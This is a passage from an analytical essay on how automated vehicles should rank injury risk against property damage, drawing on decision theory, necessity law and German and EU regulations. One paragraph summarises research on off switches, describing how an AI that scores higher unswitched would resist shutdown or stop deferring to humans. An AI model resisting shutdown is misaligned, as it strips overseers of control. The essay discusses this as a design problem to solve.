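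Regulators could instead apply the threshold to a fleet's yearly total. Huemer uses criminal trials to show the problem with totals. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted level, they will almost certainly convict an innocent person over millions of trials, so the total risk exceeds the limit. If each jury counts only its own past verdicts, a new jury might convict at 95% certainty while an experienced one needs 99%. Similarly, a yearly fleet limit could let a small manufacturer's cars take risks that the law forbids to a large manufacturer's identical cars. Each car's limit would also depend on what the rest of its fleet had done that year.

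Another proposal is to limit the risk to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch. Under such a limit, each pedestrian might face a risk far below the threshold even though the fleet is almost certain to injure someone. The limit helps with the skiers, since each faces only the 8% chance of wrongful death. Huemer replies with a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier must destroy a city. This objection is serious for automated vehicles, because a large fleet spreads small risks over many people. A limit per person is a sensible safeguard for someone who walks past the vehicles every day, but it cannot be the only limit.

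### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of ten million pills, where ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 5 million. If "a friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, and nobody may give a friend a pill. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the decision-maker may ignore all ten. Dividing the good pills in the same way makes every outcome negligible, and the theory then recommends nothing.

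A vehicle could run into this problem without anyone intending it. Suppose its planner makes a new decision ten times a second, each decision carries an injury risk of 5 in a million, and the threshold is 10 in a million. Every decision is below the threshold, but over ten seconds the risks add up to about 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the threshold.

Lee-Stronach's remedy is to ignore an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the most likely outcome of the same action. At least one outcome then always remains to consider, but Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which risks count. Smith instead judges whether a risk is negligible by its abnormality, meaning how much explanation the outcome would need if it happened. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need an explanation, such as brake failure, but picking a poisoned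 pill at random from the pile would not, however large the pile. "X or Y" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so dividing an outcome cannot make all its parts more abnormal than the whole. Probabilities still weight the outcomes that remain.

This is the most thorough defense of strict priority, and it solves the dividing problem, but it helps the delivery vehicle only in some cases. If the vehicle would touch the pedestrian only after a brake failure, the ADS may ignore that risk and stay out of the shop. But if the stopping distance varies a little with the road surface, an unlucky stop needs no special explanation. The ADS must then count the risk however small it is, and the price of 20 billion euros applies again. Smith also admits that an outcome can be abnormal and yet quite probable, so the theory could permit someone to ignore a likely death. Finally, no sensor measures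 how much explanation an event would need, so engineers would have to write out what is normal on a street or train a model to recognize it. If they trained a model, its output would determine when the strict rule applied.

### Setting the threshold, or capping the damage

Even a well-behaved threshold has to be set at a specific probability. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable and a 28% chance forbidden. He tries to derive the number from stochastic dominance, a principle that almost everyone accepts. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level.

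In Tarsney's example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a binding promise is better than any game, and breaking one is worse than missing any game. Painting then dominates going to the game exactly when the probability of a promise is at least one half, so a threshold need not be arbitrary. But one half is far too high to protect pedestrians. On the shopping street, swerving never dominates braking while braking has any chance of the best outcome, in which nobody gets hurt and nothing breaks. This holds however dangerous braking becomes, because swerving has no chance of that outcome.

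Another solution replaces the ranked list with a single score and caps how much the lesser harm can add to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions by Lazar and Lee-Stronach and by Black. Suppose an injury counts for 1,000 points and property damage, however great, can never count for more than 1. No amount of damage then outweighs a certain injury, but the vehicle may accept an extra injury risk of up to 1 in 1,000 to prevent enough damage. On the shopping street, the extra risk from braking counts for 0.01 points, so the vehicle brakes if damage to the shopfront counts for 0.02. A small change in risk never makes the score jump suddenly.

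The cap also has a drawback. Each additional euro of damage must count for less than the one before, so the second shopkeeper's loss matters less than the first's, even though nothing about the second shopkeeper justifies the difference. Smith makes the same objection about headaches. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proves a related general result. Given modest further assumptions, the view that some amount of an important good beats any amount of a trivial one conflicts with the principle that a choice should not depend on people it does not affect. The capped sum is still the better repair for a vehicle, because the designer can apply the cap to each encounter separately and rarely needs to consider damage near the limit.

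### Treating close risks as ties

Engineers might prefer to ignore small differences in risk, whatever the overall level, and the sensors can't measure such differences reliably anyway. But this rule can make the ranking circular, with one maneuver ranked above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Suppose the vehicle treats two injury risks as tied if they differ by 15 in a million or less, and breaks ties by picking the maneuver that does less damage. Besides braking or swerving into the shop, it could swerve further, into a jeweler's with its shutters down.

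| Maneuver | Injury risk per million | Damage in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 20 | 0 |
| Swerve into the shop | 10 | 200,000 |
| Swerve into the jeweler's | 2 | 400,000 |

Braking and the shop differ by 10, so they tie on risk, and braking beats the shop because it does less damage. The shop and the jeweler's differ by 8, so they also tie, and the shop beats the jeweler's for the same reason. But the jeweler's and braking differ by 18, which is too much for a tie, so the jeweler's beats braking on safety, which makes the ranking circular.

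Whichever maneuver the vehicle picks, another one ranks above it. A program that compares two maneuvers and then tests the winner against the third can end with any of the three, depending on which pair it compares first. If it repeats the comparison several times a second and the starting pair changes, the vehicle could start one maneuver and then switch to another.

Designers can stop the cycling by having the vehicle find the lowest-risk maneuver, keep every maneuver whose risk is within 15 in a million of it, and choose the least damaging of those. The vehicle then swerves into the shop. If the jeweler's were not there, however, braking would be within the margin and the vehicle would brake. Its choice between braking and the shop therefore depends on a maneuver it never uses, which violates contraction consistency, the axiom that an acceptable option stays acceptable when some of the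 alternatives are removed. Sorting risks into fixed bands, such as 0 to 15 and 15 to 30 in a million, satisfies the axiom but brings back the cliff at the edge of each band.

### Incomplete and layered preferences

The ranking could also leave maneuvers unordered when they are too close. It would place one maneuver above another only if its injury risk were lower by more than the margin, or if it were at least as good on both risk and damage and better on one. This ranking never puts a riskier maneuver above a safer one, so it cannot contain a cycle. In the example, it rules out braking, because the jeweler's is clearly safer, but leaves the shop and the jeweler's unordered. A learned model or another rule must then choose between them.

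*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues for both incomplete and strictly layered preferences. "Non-Archimedean" means that some values outweigh any multiple of certain others, as in a lexical ranking. The paper is about a machine that helps a person, learns what the person wants from their choices, and should let the person switch it off.

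The argument for incompleteness concerns the training data, which developers usually collect by showing people two options and making them pick one. Someone who finds the options incomparable, such as injuring a dog and wrecking a family's only car, may pick the first today and the second next week. A machine that assumes complete preferences will treat the change as irrational. The researchers show that a machine that considers the human irrational may stop deferring to the human, unless it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about what the human wants. But deferring requires time to ask, which a car about to hit someone does not have.

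Benavoli and colleagues apply layered preferences to the off switch. Suppose the machine's score is the value of its task plus a separate value for the state of the switch. If it scores higher with the switch unpressed, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it, and if it scores higher with the switch pressed, it has a reason to get it pressed. They therefore make the value for the switch depend on what the human has said, so that shutting down is good only after an instruction to shut down. They also rank the instruction strictly above the task, because otherwise a valuable enough task could outweigh it.

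Their proof assumes that the machine's purpose is to satisfy human preferences, a view the researchers adopt without endorsing. It also assumes that the human chooses among actions with specified results in each of a finite number of possible situations. Their explanation of why an ordinary score fails further assumes that preferences about the switch and about the task are independent of each other. They stipulate that shutdown comes first as a design requirement, so the result does not show that injuries should come strictly before property.

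Strict priority works when options often tie on the top item, so that the lower items can decide. Suppose the top item is obeying an instruction to stop. Such an instruction has usually either been given or not, and when it hasn't, every ordinary way of doing the task ties. Options almost never tie on injury risk, because it varies continuously, so a ranking that put it first would rarely reach the lower items. Even putting obedience first would cause trouble if the machine had to minimize every tiny chance of failing to obey, since it might neglect its task to keep checking the off switch.

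### What theory leaves to choice

A designer who gives every difference in injury risk priority over property cannot also let property matter in ordinary driving. This mathematical result doesn't prove that strict rankings are irrational. Letting property outweigh small risks requires a price on risk, a cap or a threshold, and the number cannot be derived from theory alone. Theory alone also doesn't settle how serious an injury must be to count or who should bear the remaining risk. Surveys can help establish how much danger people would accept to protect property.

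Decision theory does not favor learned judgment over written rules either. A weighted sum can be published just as a ranking can. A learned model that trades risk against damage also has implicit weights, which testers could estimate by raising the value of the shopfront in simulation until the vehicle changed its maneuver. Those weights might differ from street to street for no good reason, and a written formula would at least make such differences visible.

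A designer who uses a weighted sum can also keep "people before property" for serious dangers. Suppose a city values preventing an injury at 10 million euros, and no maneuver on its streets could do more than 500,000 euros of property damage. If one maneuver is more than 5 percentage points less likely to injure someone than another, the sum will favor it, as the strict ranking does. The two methods can disagree only when the difference in risk is smaller, because the sum may then accept the higher risk of injury to avoid property damage.

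## What the law of necessity permits

Courts were comparing harms to people and property long before automated vehicles existed, so the law might already contain an ordering that a machine could copy. The relevant doctrine is necessity, which covers, for example, a driver who crashes through a fence to avoid hitting a child, or a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard.

### Justified acts and excused ones

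Section 34 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) lists the conditions for a necessity defense. Suppose a person driving the delivery vehicle on the shopping street swerves into the closed shop to spare the pedestrian and is charged with damaging property. A court would check that there was a present danger to somebody's life, limb, property or another legally protected interest, and that nothing milder could have averted it. If the driver could have stopped in time by braking, the defense fails, however cheap the window was. Next, the court weighs the interests on each side, including how much danger each was in. The interest the driver protected must substantially outweigh the one he damaged. The act must also be an adequate means of averting the danger. German lawyers often use this condition to explain why a hospital may not take blood from a visitor by force, even to save a patient's life.

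An act that meets these conditions is justified, and therefore lawful. Section 35 excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to save their own life, limb or liberty, or that of a relative or another person close to them. A parent who pushes a stranger off a sinking raft to make room for their child might qualify. The act is still wrong, but the parent acts "without guilt" and goes unpunished, even without saving more than they destroyed. The excuse fails if it was reasonable to expect the person to accept the danger, for instance because they caused it.

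The distinction also affects other people at the scene. German law allows self-defense only against an unlawful attack, so a victim may fight back against someone who would merely be excused but must tolerate a justified act. Bystanders may also help with a justified act. This is easy to accept when the victim loses a window. But if a driver were justified in steering toward one person to save five, that person's family could not lawfully force the car off its new course. This is partly why lawyers are reluctant to justify killing.

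The best-known American version is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a model statute published by the American Law Institute in 1962. As quoted in the encyclopedia article *Justification*, it covers conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid an evil greater than the one the law being broken aims to prevent. The avoided evil need only be slightly greater, whereas section 34 requires a substantial difference. The Model Penal Code has influenced scholars more than legislatures. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defense.

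### Property gives way, and someone pays

A storm caught Sylvester Ploof and his family sailing on Lake Champlain, and he tied his sloop to a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat. In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (Munson, 1908), Vermont's supreme court held that, if these facts were true, Ploof had a valid claim against the dock owner because necessity entitled him to use the dock.

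Two years later, the Minnesota Supreme Court considered what a person in Ploof's position owes the property owner. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm hit. The crew kept the ship tied up, and it battered the dock. Writing for the court, O'Brien (1910) accepted that prudent seamanship required them to stay, but still made the shipowner pay for the damage. So a person may lawfully use or damage someone else's property in an emergency, but may still owe compensation.

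Germany's Civil Code reaches a similar result. *Von Schiffen, Stürmen, Stegen und Schäden* (de la Durantaye, 2014) explains that, under section 904, owners must tolerate damage to their property if it averts a present danger of disproportionately greater harm, and may then claim compensation. The Code does not specify who must pay when someone acts to protect a third person. If the delivery vehicle wrecks the shopfront to spare the pedestrian, the shopkeeper might have a claim against the vehicle's operator or against the pedestrian. De la Durantaye notes that two influential American summaries of the law also disagree on this point. A harm ordering doesn't settle who pays either, although the shopkeeper might care more about that than about why the vehicle swerved.

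Section 228 of the Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* (2021), applies when the danger comes from the property itself. It allows damage somewhat greater than the harm averted, as long as the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. The Code applies its property rules to animals with some adjustments, so someone may injure a valuable dog to stop it from biting, even if treating the bite would have cost less than the dog is worth. A vehicle that copied these rules would need to know whether an object is causing the danger, as well as whether it is a person, an animal or a thing. It would treat a driverless truck rolling toward a crowd differently from an identical truck parked across the street.

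### Killing to save others

English law traditionally gave no defense of necessity to someone who killed an innocent person. In the leading case, *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two sailors adrift in a lifeboat killed and ate the cabin boy, who was already close to death. The judges convicted them of murder. They doubted that anyone could measure one life against another, and objected that the people deciding whether the killing was necessary would be those who stood to gain from it. The Crown later reduced the death sentences to six months in prison.

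*Slaughter of the Innocents* (Lyons, 2013) retells an American case in which a ship's officer improvised a crude order of harms. After the William Brown struck ice in 1841, 41 people crowded into a leaking longboat. When the sea rose, the first mate told the crew to lighten the boat, but not to separate husbands from wives or throw any women over. Sixteen passengers died, two of them women, and all nine crew members survived. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), the judge gave the jury a different ordering. Sailors needed to handle the boat could stay, but the other sailors had no right to save themselves at the expense of passengers, to whom they owed a duty of care. Where people's claims were equal, they should have drawn lots. The jury convicted a crewman of manslaughter.

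The judge's ordering depended on the duties people owed each other. The operator of a driverless bus plausibly owes its passengers special care too. But everyone in danger in Holmes was in the boat, so the case is no guide to whether the operator may protect its passengers by harming a cyclist, whom it also has a duty not to injure.

In *Re A* (2001), England's Court of Appeal departed from the older rule. Doctors wanted to separate conjoined twins, Gracie and Rosie Attard. Rosie depended on her stronger sister's body, and without surgery both were likely to die within about six months. Surgery would give Gracie a 94% chance of survival and would certainly kill Rosie. The court authorized it, which shows that the law can sometimes approve a killing in advance. Lord Justice Brooke relied expressly on necessity. He was not excusing anyone for acting in a panic, since the doctors had time to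 plan and the judges had time to hear experts.

The circumstances in *Re A* were very unusual, however. Rosie's dependence on Gracie threatened Gracie's life, and Rosie would soon have died whatever the doctors did. A traffic equivalent might be a pile-up on a bridge in which one car is about to push all the others over the edge, and the only way to save them is to knock that car off first. A vehicle would have to establish all this within a second or so and without a judge. *Re A* does not support swerving into a pedestrian who was safe on the sidewalk.

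The Model Penal Code is more permissive. According to Lyons, its official commentary describes taking one innocent life as ethically preferable to losing many. Lyons rejects this and proposes a narrower defense based on the doctrine of double effect, which would cover some deaths that a person foresees but does not intend. A driver who turns away from five people and hits one might have this defense, but Dudley and Stephens, who needed the boy's body, would not. Like that driver, engineers who program a vehicle to steer toward the smaller group do not want anyone in that group to die. But Lyons is arguing for a change in the law, so a manufacturer could not rely on the proposal in court.

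### Kohler's driver and Welzel's railway official

Two German criminal lawyers invented cases that now look like early trolley problems. In 1915, Josef Kohler imagined a car that can no longer stop but can still turn. There are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them can escape. Kohler said a court could "certainly not" punish the driver for steering into one person when another would have died if he had driven straight on.

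In 1951, Hans Welzel described a runaway freight car racing down a steep mountain line toward a passenger train standing in a station. At the last minute, a railway official diverts the car onto a siding, where, as he expected, it kills three workers. Welzel concluded that the official was not culpable. Today's section 35 would cover the official only if a relative or someone close to him were on the train, so lawyers who want to excuse him rely on an unwritten extension of the section.

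Both lawyers asked whether to punish one man for a choice he had already made, so their answers do not settle what the railway's manual should have told its officials to do. A railway could forbid officials to divert runaway cars toward workers, because officials might misjudge the danger or because workers need to trust that the siding is safe. A court could still decline to punish an official who broke that rule in a real disaster. Software is more like the manual than the official, so a designer cannot treat Welzel's verdict as an instruction.

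### The airliner and the theater

Germany's 2005 Aviation Security Act allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. In February 2006, the German Constitutional Court struck down this power for cases where innocent people were on board. It held that the state would be using the passengers and crew as mere objects to save others, which violates the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. In the court's view, it made no difference that they would probably die soon anyway. The judges also rejected as unrealistic the suggestion that people who board a plane consent to being shot down in such a case. They left open how criminal law should treat a pilot who fired regardless.

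Like a programmer, Parliament had written a general rule for an emergency that had not yet happened. The court would not let Parliament authorize in advance an act that a criminal court might later excuse. Walking down a street surely does not amount to consent if boarding a plane does not.

But the planned killings differed from most traffic risks. A missile fired at an airliner will kill practically everyone on board, whereas a swerving car may miss, or may hit someone who survives. The air force would also have known which people it was killing, and the Ethics Commission's argument from equal risk is based on this difference. The judgment is therefore a strong objection to a rule for deliberately steering a vehicle into a bystander who will almost certainly die, but a much weaker objection to a rule for choosing a 5% risk to one person over a 60% risk to another.

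The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a less certain danger in *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011). Armed militants took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theater in 2002. Security forces pumped in a narcotic gas before storming the building, and more than a hundred hostages died. The court found that the decision to use the gas did not itself violate the right to life, because the threat was extreme and the gas left the hostages a real chance of survival. It found that the poorly planned rescue and medical care that followed did violate that right.

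Traffic resembles the theater more than the airliner because the authorities at the theater imposed a risk of death rather than near-certain death. But they gassed the hostages to rescue them, whereas a pedestrian on the sidewalk gains nothing when a car swerves toward her to save someone else. *Finogenov* therefore better supports a rule for choosing among people already in danger than one that allows endangering outsiders.

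The European Convention on Human Rights also obliges states to protect life. Some lawyers conclude that a state must justify a ban on saving the larger group as much as a requirement to save it, because people die under either rule. That is a fair objection to treating inaction as legally neutral, but it does not show that the state must choose the larger group. No court has yet ruled under the Convention on programming machines to make this choice.

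### From the driver to the programmer

Section 34 requires a present danger, or an "imminent" one in the older translation in *Necessity*. An engineer writes the software long before a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The Criminal Code also treats an offense as committed when the offender acts, regardless of when the result occurs. So on a literal reading, the engineer has finished acting before there is any danger that could justify the act.

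This objection is weaker than it looks. A sprinkler system also damages property in an emergency that did not exist when the plumber installed it, but it would be strange to call the damage unlawful for that reason. For devices that defend a house automatically, German lawyers similarly tend to ask whether an attack was under way when the device went off. The same test could work for a vehicle that damages a shopfront during a real emergency.

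The requirement that nothing milder would have worked causes more trouble for designers. A driver who sees the pedestrian has perhaps half a second to act, while a company has years to make the vehicle slow down beside parked vans, fit better brakes, or keep it off crowded streets. The Ethics Commission's Rule 5 calls for designers to use the full range of such measures to prevent dilemmas from arising. The Model Penal Code also restricts the defense for people who recklessly or negligently created the emergency. Hawaii enacted nearly the same text as *Choice of evils* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, which keeps that restriction and adds that the harm must be imminent. If the vehicle had to choose between the pedestrian and the shop only because its makers let it drive too fast, the necessity defense might not help them.

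Excuse is even harder to transfer to an engineer. Messner-Kreuzbauer traces how necessity went from an "alleged right" to an established legal principle. Kant, one of the skeptics, thought that a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank acts wrongly, but that punishing him is pointless because no penalty could frighten him more than drowning. But the threat of prison can easily influence an engineer at a desk. Section 35 also requires that the person be trying to save a relative or friend, which the engineer usually isn't.

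In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explore letting the passenger choose the vehicle's ethical approach to unavoidable accidents. This returns the decision to someone whose own life may be at stake. But a passenger who chooses before leaving home to be saved, whoever else is harmed, is not under pressure either. The choice is more like a plan than a reflex, which makes it harder to excuse.

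Even where necessity applies, it doesn't rank harms strictly. Section 34 requires weighing the degree of danger as well as the kind of interest at stake, and section 904 requires comparing the threatened harm with the damage. In the earlier example, swerving into the shop reduced the risk of injury by 1 in 100,000 and did 200,000 euros of damage. Even if preventing an injury were worth 10 million euros, that reduction would be worth only 100 euros. A court would hardly find the threatened harm disproportionately greater than the damage, so the shopkeeper would probably not have to tolerate the damage. A vehicle that strictly followed "people before property" would then be damaging the shop unlawfully. If braking carried a 30% chance of serious injury, however, the law would almost certainly permit the swerve.

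Weighing harms also has limits. Lawyers point out that there is no objective way to decide whether a Van Gogh is worth more than a family's generations-old Bible. German courts will not accept the number of lives saved as a justification for killing an innocent person. The law therefore weighs harms flexibly when property is at stake but almost never allows bystanders to be sacrificed. A designer could follow the same approach by using a weighted sum for risks to property and separately forbidding maneuvers that direct serious danger at uninvolved people. The designer would still have to choose a probability threshold for that rule, because courts have not said how likely the injury must be before the prohibition applies.

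English compensation cases are also relevant to whether a vehicle should give careless people less protection. In *Goddard and Walker v Greenwood* (2003), a pedestrian who crossed against the lights was held 80% responsible for his injuries, but the driver was liable for the rest for not keeping a good lookout. In *Eagle v Chambers* (2004), the injured woman had been walking dangerously along a main road, but the Court of Appeal gave the driver the larger share of responsibility because it considered a car a potentially dangerous weapon. Carelessness can therefore reduce a victim's compensation, but it does not entitle a driver to aim at that person. This is compatible with Gerdes's view that a vehicle should not endanger outsiders to spare someone who stepped out carelessly, but it does not support a rule that vehicles should choose to hit jaywalkers over other people.

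A designer can take practical instructions from the necessity doctrine, such as looking for a milder maneuver first, taking probabilities into account, and arranging in advance to compensate owners, but the doctrine does not supply the numbers. According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), under the Model Penal Code a judge or jury, not the person who acted, decides which harm was lesser. A manufacturer has to guess that decision beforehand, and a wrong guess will affect its whole fleet.

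### Permitted risk

Another German doctrine, permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), may suit manufacturers better. Cars kill people even when everyone drives carefully, yet society allows driving because it is so useful. Under this doctrine, someone who takes the required care in such an activity does not commit an offense merely because harm results. The doctrine focuses on how carefully a company designed and tested the vehicle and does not require a present danger or a frightened driver, so it can apply to decisions made years before a crash.

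The Ethics Commission reasoned similarly when it compared collision-avoidance systems with airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect of it to minimize the risk. The comparison works well for a sensor that fails despite thorough testing, but less well for a vehicle that swerves into one bystander to spare two other people, because the airbag has malfunctioned and the vehicle has done exactly what its designers intended.

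This could give companies an incentive to leave their priorities unwritten. A prosecutor can point to the line of code if a written rule sends a car into a bystander, but if a learned model does the same, its developers may argue that they trained it carefully and that the maneuver was one of the risks society accepts. A court that accepted this argument too readily would create that incentive. It could avoid doing so by treating tests of how a model behaves in dilemmas as part of the required care.

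Keiichi Ito's proposal, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026), would shift liability to the state. Ito, whose listed affiliation is a U.S. Attorney's Office, argues that society has accepted the dangers of cars because it benefits from them, yet has held individual drivers responsible for almost all the resulting harm. Ito considers this untenable once the driver's judgment plays no part in the accident. The proposal would treat accidents involving automated driving as justified on a ground not found in existing statutes, and make the public authorities that approve and supervise the technology liable. Manufacturers would pay into a fund modeled on compensation for nuclear damage.

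The proposal has the advantage that an injured pedestrian would not need to find a guilty programmer. It would also give the approving authority a financial reason to examine a vehicle's priorities before allowing it on the road. But compensation does not require calling the accidents justified, since Vincent shows that courts can order payment without assigning blame. The proposal could also weaken manufacturers' incentive to prevent injuries unless those with worse safety records paid more into the fund.

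## What regulators have written for automated vehicles

Regulators have already set some priorities for automated vehicles, mainly in Germany and the European Union. Some of their rules strictly rank kinds of harm, and others forbid a vehicle to act on certain information, such as a person's age. Non-subordination rules require that people outside the vehicle get at least as much protection as those inside. Other governments only specify how safely a vehicle must drive overall.

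### Rules 7 and 9 of the German commission

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving first met in September 2016 and published twenty rules the following June. Rule 7 gives the protection of human life "top priority in a balancing of legally protected interests" when a danger proves unavoidable despite every precaution. Developers must therefore program vehicles, as far as the technology allows, to accept damage to animals or property if this can prevent injury to a person.

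Rule 7 is closer to lexical priority than the German and European laws that followed. Its instruction to programmers sets no limit on the damage and covers any personal injury, however slight, although the word "balancing" might suggest a weighted sum. The rule is less clear about probabilities. It applies if the damage "can" prevent an injury, which leaves open whether it covers tiny reductions in risk. It also groups animals with property, so a vehicle could run over a dog to avoid denting a parked car without breaking the rule.

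Rule 9 strictly prohibits using personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution to choose among people. It also prohibits offsetting lives against each other, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

These sentences are compatible if the permission covers design choices that make everyone safer, such as stronger brakes, and the prohibition covers picking out someone to die. The members disagreed about a case that fits neither category clearly, in which everyone is already in danger. Suppose a vehicle is skidding toward three people on a crossing and can still be steered to hit either one of them or two. Steering toward the one does not endanger anybody who was safe, so the usual objection to sacrificing an outsider does not apply. But it still means picking her out to die because she is only one person, which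 looks very much like offsetting. The members nevertheless acknowledged the appeal of saving as many people as possible in such cases.

The last sentence of Rule 9 forbids people who take part in creating traffic risks from sacrificing those who do not. A customer at a sidewalk café is clearly uninvolved, but it is less clear whether a pedestrian on a crossing or a passenger who has only ordered a driverless taxi counts as uninvolved. The sentence therefore protects some people outside the vehicle but is not a full non-subordination rule.

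The Commission's Rule 18 allows manufacturers to deploy a system that keeps learning on the road only if it meets the safety requirements for controlling the vehicle and does not undermine the other rules. A learned model is therefore acceptable if it behaves as Rules 7 and 9 require.

A former constitutional judge chaired the panel, whose members included a Catholic bishop, the head of the German motorists' club, a consumer advocate, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. These very different people agreed that human safety comes before property, which gives that priority some support, but their rules were only advice.

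### The German Act and the "Mercedes rule"

Germany's parliament turned part of this advice into law in July 2021. Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, the system may not weight people differently by their personal characteristics.

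The Act therefore contains a strict ranking and a ban on using information, but its ranking is narrower than Rule 7's because it gives the highest priority to life and does not mention lesser injuries. If the delivery vehicle is moving at walking pace and could at worst bruise the pedestrian, nobody's life is at stake, so the system only has to weigh the pedestrian's health against the shopkeeper's property. It could reasonably brake and leave the window alone. This is arguably an improvement, since it keeps the strict rule for the gravest harm and lets the system weigh everything else, but it does not remove the difficulty with small probabilities.

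Parliament left out the ban on offsetting, the remark that reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable, and the protection of uninvolved people. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so the Act, taken alone, would let each manufacturer decide whether to count victims. The Constitutional Court's airliner judgment makes it risky to program a car to steer at a bystander, but it does not settle the case of the three people on the crossing.

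The Act also omitted any comparison between passengers and people outside the vehicle. This had become a public controversy in October 2016, within weeks of the Ethics Commission's first meeting. The American magazine *Car and Driver* published an interview with Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, who said that if a car could be sure of saving one person, it should save the one inside. The interview led to headlines like the one Nyholm recalls, about Mercedes letting its cars kill pedestrians. Daimler, the parent company, replied that the quotation misrepresented its position and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

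Von Hugo argued that a car has good control over what happens to its passengers but cannot predict how a complicated accident will continue after it swerves, so the people it avoids hitting at first might still die a moment later. This uncertainty is a reason to estimate the benefit of a swerve cautiously, but it does not justify giving passengers priority once the estimates account for it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car can either hit a pedestrian, with a 30% chance of serious injury, or hit a wall, with a 2% chance of seriously injuring its one belted passenger. A designer who counts both people equally will choose the wall, and would choose the pedestrian only by counting the passenger's injury more than fifteen times as heavily. Because cars protect the people inside them so well, treating everyone equally will often mean exposing passengers to a small risk to spare a pedestrian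 a large one.

The German government closed this gap in June 2022 with the decree that implements the Act. One clause, sometimes called the "Mercedes rule", forbids ranking the protection of other people below that of the vehicle's occupants. The clause allows manufacturers to give pedestrians more protection than passengers.

### The European regulation

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles decided not to prescribe answers to dilemmas. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate a vehicle's exact behavior in an unavoidable crash. It considered that behavior acceptable if it emerged from the way the vehicle continuously distributed risk while driving, in pursuit of safer roads and greater equality between kinds of road users. On this view, regulators should check whether any group, such as cyclists, suffers more than its share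 of harm over many trips. This approach suits learned models because it requires no written ranking, but it needs a lot of data on accidents and on how much each group uses the road.

Two years later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) nevertheless included several short rules about priorities. It governs type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle model before sale. It covers fully automated cars, buses, vans and trucks that operate in a set area or on a set route, or that park themselves.

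Point 1.1.2(d) of Annex II requires the automated driving system to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". This is a strict ranking with only one item, and it appears under ordinary driving rather than emergencies. Taken literally, it would prevent the vehicle from driving at all, as would any strict ranking that counts every small risk. The European Commission cannot have meant that, since the same regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The clause works better as an instruction to slow down near people than as a rule for comparing tiny differences in risk.

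Point 2 covers emergencies. Under 2.1.1, the system must try to avoid foreseeable collisions by braking or swerving, and must minimize risks to the safety of occupants and other road users. Under 2.1.1.1, if a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Under 2.1.1.2, it may not put the protection of occupants above that of people outside the vehicle. These clauses closely match the German texts, and the regulation came six weeks after the German decree. Like the German Act, they do not cover the number of victims. Neither the Act nor Annex II ranks animals above property, as the familiar order of people, then animals, then property does.

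Point 2.1.2 complicates the ban on using personal characteristics by adding that the system should take the vulnerability of road users into account. A child is more vulnerable than an adult in a collision and less predictable before one. A vehicle that slows down more for a child on the curb is using the child's age, but only to predict what might happen. It would violate 2.1.1.1 if it then chose to hit an adult because the child had more years to live. These two uses of age are easy to separate in a program that first predicts movements and then scores the possible outcomes. This is much harder in a single network that turns camera images into steering, because age is visible in the images and the network may use it in ways its developers did not intend.

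The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed some of the regulation's definitions, parts of its assessment procedure and its rules for automated parking. It left Annex II unchanged, so both emergency clauses remain in the current consolidated version, dated March 24, 2026.

For automated parking, the amendment almost completely avoids the question of priorities. Vehicles may drive no faster than 30 kilometers an hour and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cross or block their path. The German commission recommended this kind of prevention in its Rule 5, and it is more feasible in a parking garage than on a main road. But manufacturers still specify the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. That choice has serious consequences for toddlers, and the manufacturer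 makes it before any ranking of harms applies. A parking system that does not allow occupants must also be able to operate only when no person or animal is inside the vehicle.

### Asking for a careful driver instead

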